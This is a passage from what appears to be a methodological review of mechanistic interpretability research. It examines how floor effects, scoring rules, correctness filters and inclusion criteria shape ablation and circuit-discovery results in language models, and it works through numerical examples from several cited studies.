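The GPT-2 small column supports the objection. Huang chose these heads for their effect on copying, but disabling them also worsens the score by about 0.27 nats on sums that the model never gets right, more than ten times the average for random heads. Someone who had looked only at arithmetic could have mistaken them for part of an addition circuit. Four of the five are in the first two layers, where damage can affect every later layer, so a general role seems more likely to me than an arithmetical one.

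The DistilGPT2 results better support the use of graded scores. Ablating the selected heads lowers log-probability on arithmetic only slightly more than ablating random heads does, and this is informative because log-probability had room to fall. Accuracy would have shown almost no loss on arithmetic in either model, whatever the heads did, so the heads would have looked specific to copying in both. Log-probability was most useful in this experiment for preventing that false claim about GPT-2 small.

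Reducing the right answer's logit by 0.5 lowers its log-probability by about 0.5 nats when the answer is improbable, but by only about 0.31 nats when its probability is 44%. Equal damage to the logits would therefore look worse on arithmetic than on copying, so Huang's subtraction may understate how specific the heads are to copying. I wouldn't treat p = 0.274 as proof that they have no special role in it.

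Huang lists other limitations. Setting a head to zero produces activations the model never encountered in training, and Huang did not repeat the experiment with mean ablation. The experiment also used only one data split and one control task.

### Are sudden abilities an artefact of scoring?

Researchers had a similar argument about accuracy when comparing models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On many benchmarks, scores stayed near the floor as models grew, then rose steeply.

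Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose an answer has five tokens, and the model gets each one right independently with probability p. Its exact-match accuracy is then p to the fifth power:

| Accuracy per token | Accuracy for the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 3% |
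| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |

When a score gives credit only for fully correct answers, steady improvement on single tokens looks like a long period of failure followed by sudden success. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier work had identified on a large benchmark collection appeared under two such scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo counted how many edits separated GPT-3's arithmetic answers from the right ones, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they measured accuracy on more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

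The same arithmetic applies to ablation. If an ablation cuts accuracy per token from 90% to 80%, exact match falls from 59% to 33%, which is easy to see. If it cuts accuracy per token from 20% to 10%, exact match falls from 0.03% to 0.001%, and the score on 200 prompts will almost certainly be zero both before and after the ablation.

More recent work has found that scoring is only part of the explanation. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers, using 200 random starting points for each model size, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes the models split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The split remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous score, the loss on the worst token of each answer. A model's chance of succeeding rose gradually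 with size, so a jump between two individual models can be real even when the underlying trend is smooth.

They found the same split when they partly reset and retrained a 0.5-billion-parameter language model and tested it on four-option exam questions. With one mix of training data, some of the 80 versions scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing, and others scored close to zero. The second group hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The loss on the right answer also separated the two groups, so a large difference in a graded score can come mostly from whether a model has learned the format. In other conditions, the loss revealed groups that accuracy had hidden, particularly among models that scored very low.

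In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed models of 14 to 410 million parameters through training. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next. They present this as evidence against the scoring explanation, since probability is continuous. I find this only partly convincing because of the floor that Zhang and Nanda described. A rise from 0.00001 to 0.001 is a hundredfold improvement but looks flat on a plot that runs from 0 to 1. Log-probability would be a better test. The paper's causal evidence is stronger. The jump coincided with changes in attention patterns, and copying those patterns into the earlier checkpoint brought out much of the ability.

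The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all, because some sharp transitions also appear in continuous scores. It leaves open which transitions reflect changes in a model's internal mechanisms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these transitions are.

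Zero accuracy therefore has at least two possible causes. The model may be gradually acquiring the ability, which a graded score can measure, or it may be among the models that haven't learned the task at all. A graded score can't distinguish these cases unless it also separates knowledge of the task from knowledge of the format.

### Sampling many thousands of answers

Another approach keeps the original definition of success but samples far more answers. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) object that a smoother score doesn't measure how often the model succeeds. A loss of 1.0, for example, doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy. Their method, PassUntil, has the model generate random answers to a question until one or two are correct, up to a limit of 100,000. The estimated success rate is the number of successes divided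 by the number of attempts.

Hu and colleagues measured success rates of around 1 in 100,000 in small models that score zero on ordinary tests. These rates rose steadily with model size. They used results from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict that a model with 2.4 billion would solve 5.987% of a set of programming problems per attempt, and it solved 5.990%.

In an ablation study, sampling more attempts per prompt helps in the same way as adding more prompts. If the intact model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and an ablation halves that rate, 100,000 attempts with each version would give about 100 successes for the intact model and 50 for the ablated one, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. But ablating each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small and testing it this way would take 14.4 million attempts per prompt.

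Sampling is unnecessary when the right answer is a single token, because the model computes that token's probability in one run, and this probability is the success rate for random sampling. Sampling is useful when many different answers are correct, as with computer programs, or when the model can produce the same text through different sequences of tokens, because the probability of one reference answer then underestimates the model's chance of success.

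Stopping at the first success biases the estimated success rate upward, because a lucky early success produces a very high estimate. For a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the average estimate is about 7 in 1,000. Fixing the number of attempts in advance removes this bias.

Newer work uses repeated attempts to separate tasks that a model can't solve from those it solves unreliably. *Blind Spots* (2026) gave models 32 attempts at each computer terminal task. Tmax-9B, a small model, solved 55.1% of one task set on a single attempt and 84.0% at least once in 32 attempts. To reduce the number of attempts such tests need, *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) studies how to predict success over as many as 1,000 attempts from a budget of roughly 1 to 100 per problem, and checks the predictions against 10,000 samples per problem.

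At the floor, correct guesses can still hide a small real improvement. Hu and colleagues therefore restrict their method to tasks where guessing would score zero, since guessing alone scores 25% on a four-option question. The problem is milder for addition with small numbers, where a model that picks at random among 39 possible sums will be right 2.6% of the time. A second problem is that some models never succeed. On three of eight tasks that required models to pick up an unusual pattern from examples, at least one of the smallest models produced no correct answer in 100,000 attempts, so an ablation could not lower its measured success rate.

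## How published studies decide which tasks and examples to analyse

Researchers can use graded scores and repeated sampling to study a model that fails a task, but many interpretability studies exclude the failures. Their inclusion rules specify which tasks, model-task pairs or individual prompts to analyse. These rules keep scores above the floor, but they also limit which cases the results cover. A circuit found only on correct answers can explain the model's successes, but it may not apply to the rest of the task.

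### Choosing tasks, pairings and prompts

Researchers often select for success when they choose the task. The workflow that Conmy and colleagues describe starts from a behaviour the model already displays, such as GPT-2 small completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. A task that the model fails never enters such a study, so it doesn't need to be excluded later. The same preference affects which tasks become popular across the field. Mueller and colleagues say the indirect object task is popular because even small models do it accurately.

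A study that tests several models on several tasks also needs a rule for which model-task pairs to analyse, because some models will fail some of the tasks. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four tasks. They kept only pairs where the model had "reasonable accuracy", because they consider circuits meaningful only for behaviour that a model shows reliably. They give no numerical threshold for reasonable accuracy.

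Researchers can also drop individual prompts within a pairing, as Wang (2026) did in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*. Wang gave three small Pythia models four pairs of digits, each labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, and had them label a fifth pair. The score was the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. Wang paired each prompt with a version whose four examples followed a different rule, and kept the prompt pair only if the swing in score between the two was larger than 0.5 nats. Between 96 and 121 of 200 prompt pairs passed in each of six settings. Wang then expressed each head's effect as a fraction of the swing, so the threshold kept tiny denominators out of the average.

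Wang's rule keeps some pairs even though the model answers the clean prompt wrongly. If the right label trails the wrong one by 0.2 nats on the clean prompt and by 1.0 on the altered prompt, the swing is 0.8 and the pair stays. The rule therefore selects prompts where the examples influence the model in the right direction, even if too weakly to produce a right answer.

| Study | Level of the rule | Threshold | What it leaves out |
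|---|---|---|---|
| Conmy and colleagues | Task | The model displays the behaviour | Tasks the model fails |
| Mueller and colleagues, circuits | Pairing | Performs the task well, no number | Most tasks for GPT-2 small |
| Mueller and colleagues, causal variables | Example | Right on the original and altered prompts | Any example with an error |
| Rai and colleagues | Pairing | "Reasonable accuracy", no number | Two tasks for GPT-2 small, one for Qwen2.5 7B |
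| Li and Subramani | Pairing | Above chance | Nothing in the main experiments |
| Zhang and Nanda, facts | None of their own | None | Nothing |
| Zhang and Nanda, arithmetic | Example | Top-ranked token is right | Every wrong answer |
| Wang | Pair of prompts | Swing above 0.5 nats | 79 to 104 of 200 pairs per setting |

Zhang and Nanda used different rules for two tasks in the same paper. They drew 200 arithmetic prompts for GPT-J and discarded those where the model's top-ranked token was wrong. They did not apply this filter to the factual prompts for GPT-2 XL, which came from two existing datasets. One of these is named Known1000, so an earlier selection may already have favoured facts that the model completes correctly.

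The main text of their paper reports that GPT-2 XL has an average accuracy of 49.0% on the factual prompts. The appendix describes this figure as the average probability of the right token, and lists comparable probabilities for two other models. The appendix is more likely to be correct. The difference matters because GPT-2 small also gives the right name an average probability of 49% on the indirect object task, yet almost always gives it a higher probability than the wrong name. The factual prompts are therefore weak evidence that patching works when a model gets half of its answers wrong.

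### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues report accuracy for every pairing of model and task in their benchmark, including those they don't analyse. They write that the model "generally should be able to perform the task well" for an analysis to be meaningful, and that it should also do well on the altered prompts used for patching.

The table gives their accuracy in percent. The models saw no worked examples and always output their most probable token (greedy generation). In the multiple-choice task, the prompt states an object's colour and then asks what it is, while ARC consists of school science questions. Both tasks offer four options. Bold figures mark the pairings that appear in the circuit results.

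| Model | Indirect object | Multiple choice | Addition | Subtraction | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | **71** | **92** | **96** | **88** | **93** | **79** |
| Gemma 2 2B | **83** | **100** | 65 | 43 | **79** | 59 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | **99** | **100** | 37 | 29 | 73 | 58 |
| GPT-2 small | **92** | 6 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 3 |

If addition and subtraction count as one task, there are 20 model-task pairs, and 11 of them have circuit results. Four of the nine pairs without them involve GPT-2 small, all on tasks where its accuracy is 10% or less. Accuracy on the other five is between 29% and 73%, so low accuracy does not obviously explain all five.

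The benchmark's second part applies a stricter rule to single examples. Mueller and colleagues discard every example where the model answers either the original prompt or one of the altered prompts incorrectly. In this part, researchers propose an algorithm that the model might use, such as finding the position of the right option and then looking up its letter. They copy the activations thought to hold one variable of this algorithm, such as the position, from an altered prompt and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The rule suits this test because the proposed algorithm always gives right answers, so a model error would count against the hypothesis even if the researchers had found the right activations.

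Requiring a model to answer altered prompts correctly can remove far more questions than requiring it to answer the original ones. Qwen2.5 0.5B got 100% on the ordinary colour questions. It got 52% when the options had random letters such as E, Z, F and L instead of A to D, and 60% when the right option also moved. If a question must pass in every version, at most 52% of Qwen's questions remain, and as few as 12% if Qwen never fails both altered versions of the same question. With the best method and at the best layer, the position variable predicted Qwen's output 100% of the time. That result describes only the remaining questions, and the 100% accuracy on the original prompts does not reveal that the filter removed about half of the sample or more.

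Altered prompts may also explain one of the missing pairings. Qwen's accuracy on ARC Easy was 73% with ordinary letters and 26% with random ones. If a study patched between these two versions, the model would mostly succeed on the clean runs and mostly fail on the corrupted ones.

### Scoring can decide who is at the floor

Greedy generation is a strict test because the right answer must be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary. Mueller and colleagues also report ranked-choice accuracy, which compares only the allowed answers and takes the most probable one as the model's choice. A model's ranked-choice accuracy is never lower than its accuracy under greedy generation.

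| Model and task | Greedy | Ranked choice | Chance in ranked choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 71% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 92% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-2 small, multiple choice | 6% | 30% | 25% |
| GPT-2 small, ARC Easy | 3% | 23% | 25% |
| GPT-2 small, ARC Challenge | 3% | 23% | 25% |

A rule requiring 80% greedy accuracy would admit GPT-2 small to the indirect object task and reject Llama 3.1 8B, a model more than sixty times its size. Both models score 100% under ranked choice, which checks only whether the right name ranks above the wrong one. Llama falls short on greedy accuracy because on 29% of prompts it ranks some other continuation above both names.

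On the multiple-choice tasks, switching from greedy to ranked-choice scoring raises the floor as well as GPT-2 small's score. The model's score on the colour questions rises from 6% to 30%, but guessing among four letters would give 25%, so the rise is not good evidence of hidden ability. The public test set has only 50 colour questions, so 30% is 15 right answers. Guessing would give 12 or 13 on average, and at least 15 about one time in four. GPT-2 small is therefore at the floor under both scoring rules. The greedy score mostly shows that the model rarely answers with a suitable letter, and the ranked-choice score shows that it has no clear preference for the right one.

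The appropriate rule depends on the experiment. The benchmark's circuit results use a logit difference between two answers, which can be large even if the model never puts an allowed answer first, so ranked choice is the closer match. The causal variable results depend on the token the model outputs, so greedy accuracy is the relevant requirement. A study that selects pairings by one rule and measures effects by the other can exclude a model with plenty of room to show an effect, or include one with none.

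### Exclusions that have nothing to do with ability

Studies sometimes leave out a model for technical reasons rather than because it fails the task. Mueller and colleagues leave Gemma and Qwen out of the arithmetic circuits because these models split numbers into separate digits. The answer "91" is then two tokens, but the logit difference compares single tokens. Gemma got 65% of the additions right, higher than its accuracy on ARC Challenge.

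This exclusion is due to the score used, and a different score can avoid it. Li and Subramani included addition for the same Gemma model, and to find the addition circuit they summed the log-probability of the right answer over all its tokens. The second part of the benchmark also includes Gemma on addition, although the attempt to locate a carry-the-one variable gave chance-level results. Mueller and colleagues think the splitting of digits probably explains why Llama did better.

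Rai and colleagues excluded arithmetic for GPT-2 small, which scored 0.0%, and for Qwen2.5 7B. They cite both tokenisation and low accuracy, and the two reasons are hard to separate. Qwen scored 85.0% when asked for "the sum of" two numbers and 17.2% when asked "how much is" one plus the other, so it has not simply failed to learn addition. Mueller and colleagues state that GPT-2 represents numerical answers as single tokens, but Rai and colleagues state that it splits most two- and three-digit numbers.

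Studies also leave out some experiments on larger models because they need too much computation. Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for each connection. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections at the level that Rai and colleagues analyse, and their larger models have about a million, so they ran this method only on GPT-2 small. In the benchmark, exact patching covers only three of the 11 pairings, all with the two smallest models.

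The most direct causal tests take so much compute that they are practical only on small models, but small models are not accurate enough to be included for most tasks. In the benchmark, only the indirect object task meets both the compute and accuracy requirements for GPT-2 small, which helps explain why so much of the evidence about circuits comes from one kind of sentence.

### What counts as reasonable accuracy

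Accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a model can do a task, because guessing succeeds more often on some tasks than on others. In Rai and colleagues' entity binding task, each prompt lists which object is in which box, for example a medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and the model has to name the object in a given box. With two boxes, a model that picks one of the listed objects at random is right half the time. In another task, the prompt repeats a sequence of names and the model has to give the next one. The longest version has seven different names, so picking one at random succeeds about 14% of the time.

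| Model and version of the task | Accuracy | Random pick from the prompt | Task admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, two boxes | 50.4% | 50% | No |
| GPT-2 small, three boxes | 37.4% | 33% | No |
| GPT-2 small, five boxes | 22.6% | 20% | No |
| Qwen2.5 7B, two coloured boxes | 57.0% | 50% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 7B, longest name sequence | 52.4% | 14% | Yes |

The decisions mostly look sensible when accuracy is compared with chance. GPT-2 small does little better than picking an object from the list at random, while Qwen's 52.4% on name sequences is far above guessing. A fixed cutoff on raw accuracy could not separate these cases well, because GPT-2 small scored 54.6% on two coloured boxes, higher than Qwen on the sequences.

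Qwen performed near chance on the coloured-boxes version of entity binding, but this version was included because the accuracy rule applied to the task as a whole and Qwen did much better on most other versions. Rai and colleagues found that the full model's logit difference on the coloured boxes was almost the same as that of the model with every component ablated, so the denominator of faithfulness was close to zero. To estimate the noise, they resampled the 200 test prompts many times and compared pairs of resamples. Two estimates of the same circuit's faithfulness could differ by about 122 percentage points for the coloured boxes, compared with less than 22 for every other version in the analysis. Rai and colleagues dropped the one comparison that depended on the coloured boxes.

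Li and Subramani use a weaker standard, that accuracy should be above chance, and all five of their main models meet it on all six tasks. Accuracy is often far above chance, at 98% to 100% on the colour questions, but it ranges from 57% to 88% on true-or-false logic problems. A model that is above chance on one set of prompts may also have little headroom on another. Gemma 2 2B scored 64% on the logic prompts used to find its circuit, but only 51% in the specificity test described earlier.

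Their standard also led them to analyse Gemma 2 2B on ARC Challenge, where they measured its accuracy at 57%. The benchmark has no circuit results for this pairing, although Gemma scored 59% in its evaluation. Both choices are defensible because 57% is well above the 25% expected from guessing but well below reliable performance. Someone comparing the two papers could easily mistake this difference in inclusion rules for a difference in what the models can do.

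### The case for keeping only right answers

The probability of necessity applies only to answers that were correct before the ablation, so estimating it requires a sample of prompts the model answers correctly. Adding prompts the model already gets wrong would shrink the measured accuracy drop without providing any information about whether the component was necessary.

Filtering may also keep different mechanisms apart. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on a dataset that was half arithmetic and half entity binding. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding. The circuit from arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, so the two tasks don't share one mechanism. The mixed circuit combined parts of both mechanisms, but its high scores didn't show this. If a model uses different mechanisms for its right and wrong answers,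 a dataset containing both could produce the same kind of mixture.

This argument supports a narrower conclusion than many readers will draw, because a result from filtered prompts covers only the prompts the model gets right. A title or abstract that refers to "the circuit for addition" is misleading if the model adds correctly 40% of the time.

### What the filter does to the sample

Filtering for correct answers can create an apparent effect even when the model is guessing. Suppose a model guesses on 1,000 four-option questions and gets 250 right. A researcher keeps only those 250, so accuracy before ablation is 100%. An ablation that only reshuffles the guesses lowers accuracy on these questions to about 25%, an apparent loss of 75 points. On the original 1,000 questions, accuracy is about 25% before and after the ablation.

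Ablating a random set of components helps to expose this, provided that it changes the guesses as much. Requiring correct answers on altered prompts as well is a better way to exclude lucky guesses. If a model must answer the original question and three altered versions correctly, one that guesses independently each time passes once in 256 attempts, so about four of the 1,000 questions would pass. A model that always answers "D" gets a quarter of the original questions right, but fails when the correct option moves. The benchmark's strict filter is therefore better at excluding lucky answers than the simple filter Zhang and Nanda applied to arithmetic, although it discards more data.

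Filtering for correct answers also replaces a floor effect with a ceiling effect. When every retained answer is right, accuracy can't rise, so researchers can't identify a component that makes right answers less likely by removing it and seeing accuracy improve. Wang found groups of attention heads with this effect in all six settings. Removing them raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points on 500 new prompts that hadn't been filtered for correctness. The largest gain was from 54.6% to 61.4%, in a setting with two possible answers. A rule that admitted only models well above chance would have excluded that setting.

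The surviving prompts may also be unrepresentative of the task. When Rai and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a list of eight boxes, it correctly answered 43.4% of the questions about the first box, 10.6% about the fourth and 11.2% about the seventh. If a dataset had equal numbers of these three kinds of question, two thirds of those left after filtering for correct answers would be about the first box. A circuit found using this sample would mostly describe how the model answers questions about the start of a list.

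A circuit can depend heavily on position in the list. Qwen2.5 7B does well at all the positions tested for accuracy, but a circuit found on questions about the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Rai and colleagues made 136 comparisons like this between versions of a task that differed in one respect, such as position, wording or number of items. Each version's circuit worked on the other version in 43 comparisons, transfer worked in only one direction in 86, and it failed in both directions in seven. A one-way failure could mean that one mechanism includes the other, so only the seven are strong evidence of separate mechanisms. Still, in 93 of the 136 comparisons, at least one circuit failed to transfer across a change that a researcher might consider superficial. A filter that shifts the mix of prompts could therefore unintentionally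 change the circuit that a study finds.

### Wrong answers are easier to change

There is also direct evidence that right and wrong answers respond differently to intervention. Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026) measured how hard they had to push a model's activations before its answer changed (*Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*). They used a tool that estimates, for each token, the direction in activation space that makes the model more likely to output that token later. For each question, they found the token the tool most often ranked first across the last ten layers. They then pushed the activations in those layers towards or away from that token, increasing the strength in small steps until the answer's meaning changed.

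The *causal robustness margin* is the smallest push that works. A margin of 0.05 means a push 5% as large as the activation. The average margin was larger for right answers than for wrong ones in all 15 combinations of three models and five question sets. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, it was 0.151 for right answers and 0.047 for wrong ones. The gap was much smaller for Gemma 3 12B on medical questions (0.099 for right answers and 0.077 for wrong ones).

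The two groups overlap considerably. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the wrong one has the smaller margin 56% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. A correctness filter still favours steadier answers. A small intervention that rarely changes the output on the prompts a study keeps may change it more often on the prompts the filter removed. Many of those changes would not affect accuracy, because one wrong answer can replace another.

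The result does not establish that wrong answers come from different mechanisms. A right answer may have a larger margin over its nearest competitor, so changing it would take a stronger intervention even if the same computation produced it. Komanduri and colleagues found that margins tend to be larger when the model gives the same answer repeatedly and when its token probabilities are less spread out, which fits this explanation. They intervened by steering activations along chosen directions, and ablating a head or a circuit might affect right and wrong answers differently.

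### Errors can be behaviour too

Some failures are systematic, but an accuracy rule treats every failure as an absence of behaviour. A tendency to name the first object, whatever the question, could explain GPT-2 small's scores on the list of eight boxes. That tendency would have causes inside the model, which researchers could look for with the usual methods. The formal definition of a task by Conmy and colleagues allows for this, since it requires only that the model's predictions have "a noticeable pattern", not that they be correct.

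Mueller and colleagues recognise this gap. One of their two circuit scores measures how closely a circuit matches the full model, including components that hurt performance, and they intend it partly for studying undesirable behaviour. They suggest that the causal variable tests could also be extended to explain when models fail. A researcher would then ask what makes the model give its usual wrong answer, "medicine", rather than the correct "rose", and measure the logit of "medicine" against that of "rose". Because the model prefers "medicine", an intervention has room to reduce the difference.

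A study can often keep both the prompts the model originally answered correctly and those it got wrong. Running the same ablation on each group separately, with a graded score, would show whether the component has similar effects on both. The correctly answered prompts would still provide the test of necessity. If the results agree, there is less reason to worry about excluding the prompts the model got wrong. Any difference would be a finding about how the model fails.

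### What a study should report

Clean accuracy is the most important number, and it should be measured on the same prompts as the ablation because it can vary between measurements. Li and Subramani, for example, report both 64% and 51% for one model on logic problems. Accuracy for each version of the task is even more useful, because an average can hide large differences. For Qwen2.5 7B on arithmetic, changing only the wording made the difference between 17.2% and 85.0% accuracy.

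The chance level and the scoring rule belong next to the accuracy figure. "GPT-2 small scores 6% on multiple choice" suggests that the model is far below chance, while "30%" suggests that it is slightly above. A usable report would say that the model scores 6% when it can answer with any token and 30% when only the four letters are considered, on 50 questions where guessing among the letters would score 25%. Readers could then see that the model has no reliable knowledge for an ablation to remove.

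Studies that filter examples should report the number before and after filtering for each model. Wang does, which makes it possible to check whether changing the rule in the examples moved the model's preference in the right direction more often than the wrong one. If it moved both ways equally often, fewer than half of the pairs could pass the 0.5-nat threshold. The highest count, 121 of 200, is hard to explain that way, but the lowest, 96, doesn't rule out that explanation on its own. Counts also matter when comparing models, because two models may pass the same filter on different prompts. Comparing them only on prompts that both got right would remove that difference, but the sample would be smaller and easier.

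Finally, researchers should set the rule before they see any effect of an intervention. Cutoffs of 50% and 60% sound equally reasonable, but the higher one would remove Qwen's longest name sequences and the two coloured boxes from the study by Rai and colleagues. Someone who already knew which versions supported the hypothesis could be biased in choosing a cutoff without noticing. Some problems appear only during the analysis, such as the vanishing denominator for the coloured boxes. Rai and colleagues reported what they dropped because of it and why, so readers can see that it affected one comparison out of 137.

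## Studies that reached the floor, in subtasks and in early training

An inclusion rule doesn't always prevent floor effects. A model can have respectable average accuracy on a set of questions and still fail one kind of question almost completely. Also, a model that does a task well at the end of training did it badly at the start, so anyone who studies how its mechanisms develop has to deal with those early failures.

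### A failing subtask inside a passing average

In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for tree structure in the activations of language models. They trained linear probes, which are linear maps from activations to a quantity of interest, to recover a node's depth in a tree and the number of steps between two nodes. Then they removed the few directions in activation space that the probes use and checked whether the model still answered correctly.

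Most of Dawes and colleagues' experiments used small artificial trees. For a more natural test, they gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model questions from HiBench, a benchmark for reasoning about hierarchies. In a pilot of 1,000 questions, the model did best on multiple-tree reasoning, answering 65.41% correctly, so they chose two subtasks from that category for the ablations. One is about leaves, the nodes with nothing below them, and the other is about common ancestors, the nodes that two others both descend from.

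The table shows how many of the 165 held-out questions the model got right. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| | Questions | Intact model | Probe directions removed | Random directions removed | Whole activation set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common ancestor | 82 | 33 (40.24%) | 33 (40.24%) | 35 (42.68%) | 0 |
| Leaf | 83 | 2 (2.41%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both together | 165 | 35 (21.21%) | 33 (20.00%) | 35 (21.21%) | 0 |

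Dawes and colleagues call the leaf result "not interpretable causally" because the baseline was so close to the floor. The leaf scores support this, since removing the probe directions, removing the same number of random directions and wiping out the layer's activation all give a score of zero. On common-ancestor questions, the same three interventions leave 33, 35 and 0 correct answers, so the score there can at least distinguish a small intervention from a total one.

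The model answered two leaf questions correctly at baseline, too few to support a conclusion in either direction. The probe ablation and the random ablation each reduced accuracy to zero. That is a loss of 100% of baseline performance but only 2.41 percentage points, the most any ablation could have caused.

The pooled scores in the bottom row hide all this. Removing the probe directions lost two correct answers, both on leaf questions, and removing random directions lost the same two. But the random ablation also happened to gain two answers on common ancestors, so its pooled score stayed at 35 (21% of the questions), while the probe ablation's fell by two. From the pooled scores alone, removing the probe directions therefore appears to have a small, specific effect.

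The problem was not visible in the pilot either. An accuracy of 65.41% for a whole category would satisfy most inclusion rules, and a reader could not tell from that average that the model would get 2 of 83 questions right in one of the category's subtasks.

### An unchanged score with many changed answers

On common-ancestor questions the model scored well above the floor, and its accuracy was exactly the same before and after the probe ablation. Dawes and colleagues also report how many right answers survived each ablation and how many wrong answers it corrected. These counts show that the probe ablation made many right answers wrong and corrected an equal number of wrong ones, so the unchanged accuracy doesn't mean that the probe directions don't matter.

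| | Right answers kept | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Total right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe directions removed | 17 of 33 (51.52%) | 16 | 16 of 49 (32.65%) | 33 |
| Random directions removed | 24 of 33 (72.73%) | 9 | 11 of 49 (22.45%) | 35 |

The probe ablation changed whether the model was right on 32 of the 82 questions, and the changes cancelled out. The necessity score that Li and Subramani use would be (35 − 33)/33, or 0.06. The ablation made 48% of the originally right answers wrong, compared with 27% for the random directions. This share estimates the probability of necessity.

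This second trap is most dangerous at intermediate accuracy, such as 40%, because the model has many wrong answers that an ablation could correct and many right answers that it could make wrong. At 0% or 100% accuracy, only one of these changes is possible.

Dawes and colleagues take the lower retention as a sign that the probe directions matter to the model's behaviour, but they describe the evidence outside their artificial trees as exploratory. The probe ablation left seven fewer right answers than the random ablation. Both ran on the same 33 questions, so the statistical significance of this difference depends on how much the two sets of lost answers overlap. The two-sided p-value would be 0.016 if the probe ablation also lost all nine answers that the random one lost, and 0.23 if the two sets had no answer in common.

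The difference could also come from how much each removal disturbs the activations. The probes work within the ten directions along which activations vary most, and in most layers these contain about 90% of the total variance. A few random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions contain almost none. Removing the probe directions is therefore much more disruptive, which could change more answers whether or not those directions represent trees. On the artificial trees, Dawes and colleagues also tried a stricter control, removing the same number of high-variance directions, and accuracy fell by roughly as much as it did when they removed the probe directions. They report no such control for HiBench.

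The corrected answers also fit this explanation. If an ablation made the model start each question afresh, with a 40% chance of success whatever it had answered before, the model would keep about 40% of its right answers and correct about 40% of its wrong ones. Under the probe ablation it kept 52% and corrected 33%, which is much closer to this pattern than the 73% and 22% under the random ablation. The model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so an early disturbance can easily change its conclusion.

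In their main experiment on artificial trees, Dawes and colleagues ablated only on questions that the model had originally answered correctly. With the same filter, accuracy on HiBench would have fallen by 48 percentage points for the probe directions and 27 for the random ones, and the result would not have shown that total accuracy was unchanged.

The filter also leaves very little data when a model is near the floor. The smallest chat model solved 2.5% of the artificial tree problems, which left 13 questions for the ablation. Each question therefore accounts for 7.7 percentage points of the ablation result, and Dawes and colleagues list such small samples as a limitation.

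### Rankings below chance

Researchers can have the same problem when they remove parts of the prompt instead of parts of the model. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen language models to predict a participant's next choice, using 10.7 million choices that people had made in psychology experiments.

To find out which information the models use, they tested eight of them on 27 experiments with increasingly bare prompts. The first version was the full prompt. The second left out the task instructions. The third replaced the content of the stimuli and feedback with placeholders such as "a shape", and the fourth contained little more than the participant's earlier choices. Oh and Gobet measured how much of the model's predictive ability survived each change:

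retention = (ln k − loss with the reduced prompt) / (ln k − loss with the full prompt)

The loss is the average negative log-probability of the participant's choice, and k is the number of options. Guessing evenly among the options gives a loss of ln k, so retention is 1 when the model loses nothing and 0 when it does no better than guessing.

Average retention was 1.00, 0.84, −0.12 and −0.26 for the four versions. Zero is the chance level, but retention can fall below it because a model that is confidently wrong has a higher loss than one that guesses evenly. In an experiment with two options and a full-prompt loss of 0.45, retentions of −0.12 and −0.26 would mean that the model gives the actual choice a typical probability of about 49% and 47%, compared with 50% for guessing evenly.

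If every removal takes away useful information, retention should fall at each step, and it did in 18 of the 27 experiments. Oh and Gobet found that in five of the nine exceptions, the only inversions were between two conditions already at or below chance. They count the other four as genuine reversals. The distinction is sensible because when neither prompt lets the model predict anything, the order of the scores can't show which prompt was more informative.

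The same reasoning should apply to the 11.7% of the total loss of retention that Oh and Gobet attribute to the last of the three steps, where the layout of the trials disappears. On average, the models start that step just below chance and end further below it. This drop may reflect growing overconfidence on prompts unlike those in training more than the loss of information the models had been using. The 75.7% attributed to the content of stimuli and feedback doesn't have this problem, since most of that fall happened above chance.

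### Checkpoints from early in training

Every language model begins training at the floor. To see when a mechanism forms, researchers study checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training.

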